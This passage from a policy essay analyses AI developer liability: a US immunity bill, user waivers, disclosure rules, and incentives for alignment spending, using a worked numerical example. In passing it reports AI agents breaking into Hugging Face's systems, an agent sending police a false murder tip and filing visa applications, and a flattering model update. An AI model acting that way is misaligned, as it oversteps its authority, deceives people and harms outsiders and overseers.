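- Also publish the model specification, which includes the system prompt, any constitution used in training and the instructions given to human raters. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.
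- Give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it suits.
- Update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material kind of failure.

The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. It would override state law, except for claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

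The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it. Congress has not passed it, although it was written to take effect on December 1, 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Meeting these conditions takes far more than the sentence beside Ana's box. A radiologist who learned that a tool often missed small tumors in dense tissue could check those scans herself. Senator Lummis's office argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals already have a duty to verify what they rely on and stand behind their advice, and that differing state rules discourage investment. The argument about duty is persuasive when the professional was careless. A doctor who prescribes ten times the normal dose because an AI assistant suggested it can't reasonably hold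 only the developer responsible.

The argument is much less persuasive when the professional was careful. Suppose a developer skips a cheap test that would have shown its tool missing a type of tumor. A radiologist reads the documentation and checks the scan properly, but misses the tumor too. The patient can't recover her $400,000 in losses from the radiologist, who wasn't negligent, and under the bill she couldn't recover them from the developer unless it had been reckless. The bill would then leave her with the loss instead of shifting responsibility to the radiologist.

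The bill's definition of "error" covers false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, as well as any failure of the product to perform as claimed. The immunity would therefore cover the foreseeable errors that negligence law most clearly expects developers to prevent.

The 30-day period is another weakness. A developer that discovered on May 1 that its model misread a common scan could wait until May 31 to update its documents and still keep its immunity for harm to patients in the meantime, unless a court considered the delay reckless. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused.

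The bill also doesn't require any regulator to check the documents, whereas the Food and Drug Administration reviews a new drug's label before the drug goes on sale. The learned intermediary rule still lets patients sue over a drug's other defects, while the bill would block most claims over a negligently designed AI tool.

The patient hasn't agreed to any of this and may not even know that her doctor used AI. Stein mentions a report that a Minnesota health system regularly used AI to help plan patients' discharges without telling them. If Ana asked the assistant about her medicine herself and got a wrong answer, the bill would leave her claim against the developer intact. She could lose that claim if her doctor asked the same question for her and got the same answer, even though consulting a doctor is more sensible.

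The immunity also covers claims by people who are not patients or clients. If an engineer used an AI tool to calculate the loads on a footbridge and the bridge fell on a passing cyclist, the developer could claim immunity from the cyclist's lawsuit.

Congress could instead preserve the claims of patients and bystanders, and let hospitals and engineering firms agree to reimburse the developer when their staff ignore a specific warning. This would hold professionals to their agreements without taking claims away from people who never agreed to anything. But developers would get less in return for publishing their specifications and test results, so fewer might publish them.

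## Effects on developers' incentives to align their systems

Giving developers immunity in exchange for published test results makes sense only if they still have a reason to make their systems safer. The same goes for any rule that lets a user's consent protect the developer. A developer knows before any harm occurs who would have to pay for it, and may spend more or less on alignment as a result.

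### What the work is worth

Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's users suffers a $200,000 harm every year, such as an illness or the loss of her savings. The expected harm is $200 per user. The developer could spend $60 per user on more alignment work, such as improving the reward signals and testing more medical answers, which would cut the rate to one in 4,000 and the expected harm to $50.

The work lowers the total cost per user from $200 to $110 ($60 for the work plus $50 for the remaining injuries), so it is worth doing. For a developer with a million users, the work would cost $60 million and prevent 750 of 1,000 injuries.

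The developer will do the work only if it gets at least $60 of the $150 reduction in harm, either by paying less in damages or by charging higher prices.

| Situation | Most the developer can gain from the work, per user | Does it spend the $60? |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for all harm | $150 | Yes |
| Waiver, and users see the whole risk | $150 | Yes |
| Waiver, and users see 20% of the risk | $30 | No |
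| Waiver with a generic disclosure | $0 | No |
| Waiver, users see the whole risk, but 70% of the harm falls on outsiders who can't recover | $45 | No |

### Users who see the whole risk

Even with a waiver, a developer could still have a reason to do the alignment work, because users who understood the risk would pay up to $150 more for the safer assistant. If the developer charged each user $100 more, it would keep $40 of that after paying for the work, and the user would be $50 better off.

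Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient arrangement whoever is legally liable. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) applied this argument to sellers and their customers. Customers who know each seller's risk look for the lowest "full price", the market price plus the losses they expect to bear, so sellers take appropriate care even if they aren't liable.

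On these assumptions, a waiver is better than liability because it avoids legal fees. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, reach this result for an idealized market. If legal fees add a dollar to every dollar of damages, the total cost when a liable developer does the work is $160 per user ($60 for the work, $50 in damages and $50 in fees), compared with $110 under the waiver. So there is an economic argument, as well as one from freedom, for letting well-informed adults sign away their claims.

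### Users who misjudge the risk

Michael Spence showed in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977) what happens when buyers misjudge risk. If Ana and other users perceive only a fraction $f$ of the risk, they will pay at most $150f$ dollars more for the safer assistant. The developer does the work only if $150f \ge 60$, which requires users to perceive at least 40 percent of the risk.

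Overestimating the risk also causes waste. Suppose a second round of work would cost $70 per user and reduce the expected harm by another $40. Users who thought the risk was twice as high as it is would pay up to $80 for this, so the developer would do work that costs more than it saves.

Strict liability avoids both errors in a competitive market, because the developer pays for the actual harm regardless of what users believe. But Polinsky and Rogerson found in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* that negligence can be the better rule when buyers underestimate losses and sellers have a lot of market power. Such sellers already charge too much and sell too little, and strict liability would raise their prices further. This could matter for AI, since only a few companies sell the strongest models. Under negligence, a developer would still do the $60 of work if courts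 considered it careless to skip it.

### What a generic disclosure earns

Suppose one developer does the work and its rival doesn't, but both show their users the generic sentence beside Ana's box. Ana can't tell which assistant is safer, so she won't pay more for either, and the careful developer gets nothing for the $60 per user it spent.

Shavell describes restaurants whose customers know the average risk of food poisoning across restaurants, but not the risk at any particular one. A restaurant that took more care couldn't charge more, because customers wouldn't know its meals were safer. All the restaurants would therefore take too little care, even though every customer had knowingly accepted the average risk. Shavell concludes that, on these assumptions, courts "ought not to allow the defense of assumption of risk".

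His conclusion closely fits the generic sentence. It also means that teaching the public about chatbots in general would not solve the problem, because users could know the exact average failure rate and still give no developer a reason to improve on it.

Developers can lose from this too. Daughety and Reinganum note that buyers who can't observe care will expect the minimum and pay accordingly. Ana would treat every assistant as one that causes $200 of harm a year. A developer that promised to pay for all harm would have a reason to do the alignment work, and Ana would know it. With legal fees equal to damages, the total cost would be $160 instead of $200, saving $40 for the two to share. The promise would be worthwhile unless fees exceeded $1.80 per dollar of damages.

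Liability also affects which assistant is cheaper to sell. Leaving legal fees aside, a liable developer that does the alignment work has costs of $110 per user beyond ordinary production, while its careless rival has costs of $200, so the safer assistant can be sold for less. Without liability, the safer assistant costs $60 more per user. Its developer might try to signal safety by charging a very high price, but that would drive customers away.

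Some users will assume that any assistant on sale must be safe. According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of such optimists among consumers raises profits on safer and less safe products alike, and gives sellers less reason to disclose anything voluntarily.

### Harm to outsiders

If 70 percent of the harm fell on people like Ben, and they couldn't recover anything, perfectly informed users would pay only 30 percent of $150, or $45, for the safer assistant. The developer wouldn't do the work, and no disclosure to users could change that, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

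Outsiders may be unable to recover damages because the developer is bankrupt or because they don't know who harmed them. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A smaller company might never have found out who was responsible.

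If outsiders can recover in full, the work saves the developer $105 in damages to them, which is enough to justify it even if every user has signed a waiver. In this example, liability to outsiders is sufficient whenever they suffer at least 40 percent of the harm. Ben's right to sue can therefore protect Ana too, as long as the same work prevents harm to both of them. An indemnity weakens this protection by letting the developer pass the cost of Ben's claim on to Ana, who probably didn't account for it when she decided what the assistant was worth.

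Shavell adds that a careful seller may still sell too much. After the work, the assistant causes outsiders $35 of expected harm for each user. Under negligence, a careful developer doesn't pay for this harm, so someone who values the assistant at only $20 more than its price will still sign up. Under strict liability, the developer would add the $35 to the price, so that person wouldn't sign up.

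### Careless users

If the developer pays for everything, Ana has less reason to be careful. Suppose that checking doses and confirming payments takes $5 worth of her time a year and reduces the remaining expected harm from $50 to $30. The checks are worth making, but someone who is certain of full compensation gains nothing from them. (This is more realistic for stolen savings than for wrong doses, since people don't want to be ill even if somebody will pay them for it.)

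Comparative fault can restore Ana's reason to check. If a court would reduce a user's damages by 20 percent for not checking, skipping the checks would cost her an expected $10 a year, more than the $5 that checking costs her.

Shavell proved, however, that a liability rule based only on the harm and each side's level of care can't make both sides take proper care and also limit their activity properly. Each would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible. In one of his examples, a power mower owner who will be compensated for any accident has no financial reason to mow less often. An assistant with a flat monthly fee raises the same problem, because Ana pays nothing extra for asking it to make another risky payment. The developer could partly address this by charging a small fee for each payment to a new account.

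### A shield for learned behavior

A law could excuse developers for learned behavior but hold them liable when a rule they had written failed. Suppose the $60 pays for coded checks that block dangerous doses and suspicious payments. Under this law, a developer without these checks would pay nothing, because all the harm would come from learned behavior. A developer that added them would spend $60 and might owe another $50 for harm the checks failed to stop, so the safer assistant could cost its developer $110 more per user.

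A law that excused developers from liability for unpredictable behavior would give them a reason to specify less about how their systems should behave and to test them less. A company can more easily call a failure unpredictable if it has never published the intended behavior or measured how often the failure occurs. California's AB 316 blocks the most direct form of this defense, the argument that the AI acted autonomously. A waiver covering "unpredictable behavior" could still create much the same incentive wherever courts enforced it.

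### A shield for disclosed failures

A better liability shield would cover only failures that the developer had measured and disclosed, so the developer would have to test the assistant to qualify. Users could also compare the two assistants' failure rates, one in 1,000 and one in 4,000. Since hardly anyone reads the terms, these rates would probably have to appear somewhere more visible, such as in a safety rating or an insurance premium.

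But a duty to disclose can discourage testing. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. Suppose Ana's developer doesn't know whether its new model harms one user in 1,000 or one in 4,000, and both are equally likely. Users who know this each expect $125 of harm. If the developer has to publish whatever it finds, it can charge $75 more after a good result but must charge $75 less after a bad one, so on average it gains nothing from testing. If it may hide bad results, it still gains $75 half the time, and loses little the other half as long as users assume it hasn't tested. In the full model, testing has some value even when disclosure is mandatory, but less than when disclosure is voluntary.

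AI companies may already have an incentive not to look for misbehavior by their systems. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic apparently discovered this months later while reviewing its agents' logs. The White House then ordered leading AI companies to disclose all such incidents immediately. The order is easy to defend, but a company that must report whatever it finds in its logs has less reason to search them.

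Polinsky and Shavell say that this drawback would disappear if regulators could perfectly control how much companies test. In practice, regulators know too little to do that. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. If a safe harbor required AI developers to run a list of tests, they might similarly run only those tests.

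Under strict liability with full compensation, the disclosure rule makes no difference in the model. Users don't need to know the risk, because the developer will pay for any harm. The developer still wants to know it, because after a bad test result, $60 of work could save $150 in damages. Liability therefore encourages testing, which is a reason to be cautious about offering complete immunity in exchange for disclosure.

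Published test results can also hurt a developer in court, as the specific sentence about doses could. If the safe harbor saved a developer $50 per user in ordinary damages, but publishing the results added $70 per user in expected punitive damages, the developer would do better not to test. One remedy would be to bar plaintiffs from using a disclosure as evidence of the developer's fault if it was made promptly. American courts already apply a similar rule to repairs made after an accident, so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

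This protection should not cover releasing a system with a known and cheaply avoidable fault. Otherwise, a developer could publish the one-in-1,000 figure, decline to spend the $60, and keep its immunity.

The law could also hold a developer to the rate of harm it discloses. With a disclosed rate of one in 4,000 and a million users, a developer should see about 250 harms a year. If the harms are independent, more than 300 would occur by chance only about once in a thousand years, so the developer could agree to pay for every harm above 300. A developer that had skipped the alignment work and published the same rate would save $60 million but face about 700 such claims, worth $140 million. Harms from an AI system aren't fully independent, because one bad update can affect every user, but the developer, not the users, controls the updates.

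Finally, a developer with a liability shield should still have duties after the sale. Daughety and Reinganum show that a company with no liability gains nothing by telling customers about a danger it discovers later. Strict liability, or a duty to warn after sale, gives it a reason to tell them when the danger is serious enough. This matters a good deal for AI developers because they can learn about new failures from millions of conversations.

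### Whether disclosing makes companies behave worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can change the behavior of the person who makes it. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar they had seen briefly from a distance. They received advice from other participants who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

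Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those with an incentive to push the guess upward suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about the incentive and about $24 when they did. The guessers discounted the advice more heavily when they knew, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and they earned less.

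*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a later paper by the same researchers, examines two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel morally free to exaggerate because they have given a warning. The second explanation could apply at an AI company, where a manager might be more comfortable releasing a model they have doubts about because every user has ticked a box acknowledging that it may behave unpredictably.

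Other experiments have found that disclosure works better. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and social norms may reduce the harmful effects, but argue that experiments with favorable results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. All this research concerns biased advice rather than product safety, so it only suggests how AI developers might respond. Still, it gives lawmakers a reason to check whether companies test less after a disclosure rule takes effect.

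### Does liability make products safer?

The example assumes that developers respond to the threat of lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that this threat makes widely sold products much safer, because companies already lose customers when their products hurt people and regulators set standards for many products. Victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive.

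They cite studies of three industries:

- **Small aircraft.** Manufacturers' annual liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but fatal accident rates didn't fall any faster.
- **Cars.** A study of the years 1950 to 1988 found no measurable effect of liability on deaths. Case studies suggested that liability had sometimes hastened safety improvements but had never been necessary for them.
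- **Childhood vaccines.** Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year to 217, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this evidence is too thin to justify abolishing a body of law. Aircraft and vaccines are unusual. Most of what makes a plane fly also makes it safe, so its maker would care about safety even without liability, and biology limits how far anyone can redesign a vaccine. Markets can also react too late. Defective Firestone tires probably caused several hundred deaths before the company recalled them. Lawsuits often uncover facts that journalists and regulators then act on, so the market might work less well without lawsuits. Goldberg and Zipursky also object that Polinsky and Shavell leave out the basic principle that someone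 wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable.

The GPT-4o update fits Polinsky and Shavell's view, since OpenAI withdrew it within days without anyone having to sue. But the update's flattery was easy to notice, and Polinsky and Shavell accept that market pressure is weaker when harm is rare, delayed or hard to trace to a product. An illness caused by a slightly wrong dose may be all three. American regulators also don't approve chatbots before release as they do new drugs. Liability may therefore add more for AI assistants than for aircraft, even on Polinsky and Shavell's argument.

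They also think the case for liability is much stronger when the victims are strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, because strangers can't punish a company by buying from someone else. Ben and Hugging Face are strangers in this sense.

The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that courts may judge new kinds of risk more harshly than familiar ones, which could discourage products that are safer overall. An assistant that prevented ten dosing mistakes for each one it caused would be a great improvement, but only the patient it harmed would have a reason to sue. The developer can recover some of the value of the prevented mistakes by charging users for a better service, but this would be harder if it gave the model away.

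### Harms too large to pay for

Liability gives a developer the right incentive only if the developer can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a one in 10,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend $2 million a year on removing the risk, although society would gain an expected net $98 million a year.

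In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. If such a failure has a one in 20 chance each year of causing a modest accident, an extra award of about $2 billion per accident would raise the company's expected payments by about $100 million a year. Weil would allow these awards even if nobody had been malicious or reckless. He also favors strict liability and compulsory insurance.

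The proposal suits incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, where the known damage was small but the failure was alarming. But estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened is largely guesswork. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensatory award, and a $2 billion punitive award for a $10 million accident would be 200 times the compensatory award.

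Waivers could weaken Weil's scheme without users noticing. If Ana waives a small claim, the court may be unable to impose the larger penalty, which would have protected other people.

Porcaro argues for strict liability on different grounds. American courts already apply it to ultrahazardous activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however careful people are. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can fully remove its risk to digital infrastructure. Courts traditionally also consider whether an activity is in common use, so the argument is weak for chatbots, which are widely used. It is stronger for tests of hacking models with their safeguards switched off, which only a few companies run.

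Kahn, who compares AI developers with the owners of tigers, also sees disadvantages in strict liability. It might not work, it could restrict open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. In the example, an open-source developer that gives its model away has no subscription income to pay for even the $50 of harm per user that remains after careful work.

Insurance could help developers pay claims and also reward alignment. An insurer that could tell the two assistants apart might charge about $50 per user for the safer one and $200 for the other. If it couldn't, both developers would pay the same premium and neither would gain by making its assistant safer, just as with a generic disclosure. Insurers therefore need specific test results even more than users do.

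The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The uncertainty that Anthropic described to investors is also a problem for insurers, who can't easily set a premium without knowing who will have to pay.

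Without insurance, a rich developer still has to consider the damages it may owe, perhaps more carefully than it would with insurance, but a small one may take the risk and go bankrupt if it owes more than it can pay.

### The dispute over new liability rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, separate from the new product rules. It would have made negligence claims easier to prove by letting courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

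Rules of proof can determine whether a developer does the work. Under negligence, a developer that spends the $60 owes nothing. If it skips the work and only one victim in four can prove her case, it pays $50 per user in damages, so skipping the work is cheaper. If half the victims can prove their cases, it pays $100, so doing the work is cheaper. The withdrawn directive could have changed a developer's choice in this way without changing what counts as careless.

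The European Parliament returned to the subject on October 22, 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development. She compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" instead of innovation.

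Van Sparrentak's comparison with a phone charger helps her case less than it seems to, because the new product rules already treat software much like one. But those rules exclude purely financial losses, compensate only individuals, and apply only to products that someone has put on the market or into service, so Hugging Face would probably receive no compensation under them. Her proposal to cover testing addresses the gap for products not yet on the market or in service.

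Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right politician, said that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. That could make developers more careful, but fines go to the authorities, not to the people harmed. Parts of the Act are also not yet in force.

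The disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a center-right German politician, was among those who saw gaps in the law after the summer's incidents. Voss has also criticized the Commission for enforcing the AI Act too weakly.

Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asks governments to require developers, businesses that offer AI services, and users to secure the systems they control.

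Altman's threshold would direct liability toward systems that can do great damage to outsiders, where users' choices give developers the least reason to be careful. But it would do nothing about an assistant that recommends wrong doses but can't hack. OpenAI's proposal to share security duties with users could also let developers blame those users, unless lawmakers made clear who was responsible for what.

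US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected the idea that government should shield AI companies from liability. "We cannot absolve you of responsibility," he said (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He thought such a shield would be good for the companies but bad for the American people. The same is true in the example whenever users can't tell a safe assistant from a dangerous one. The developer saves $60 per user, while its users and their neighbors bear another $150 of expected harm.
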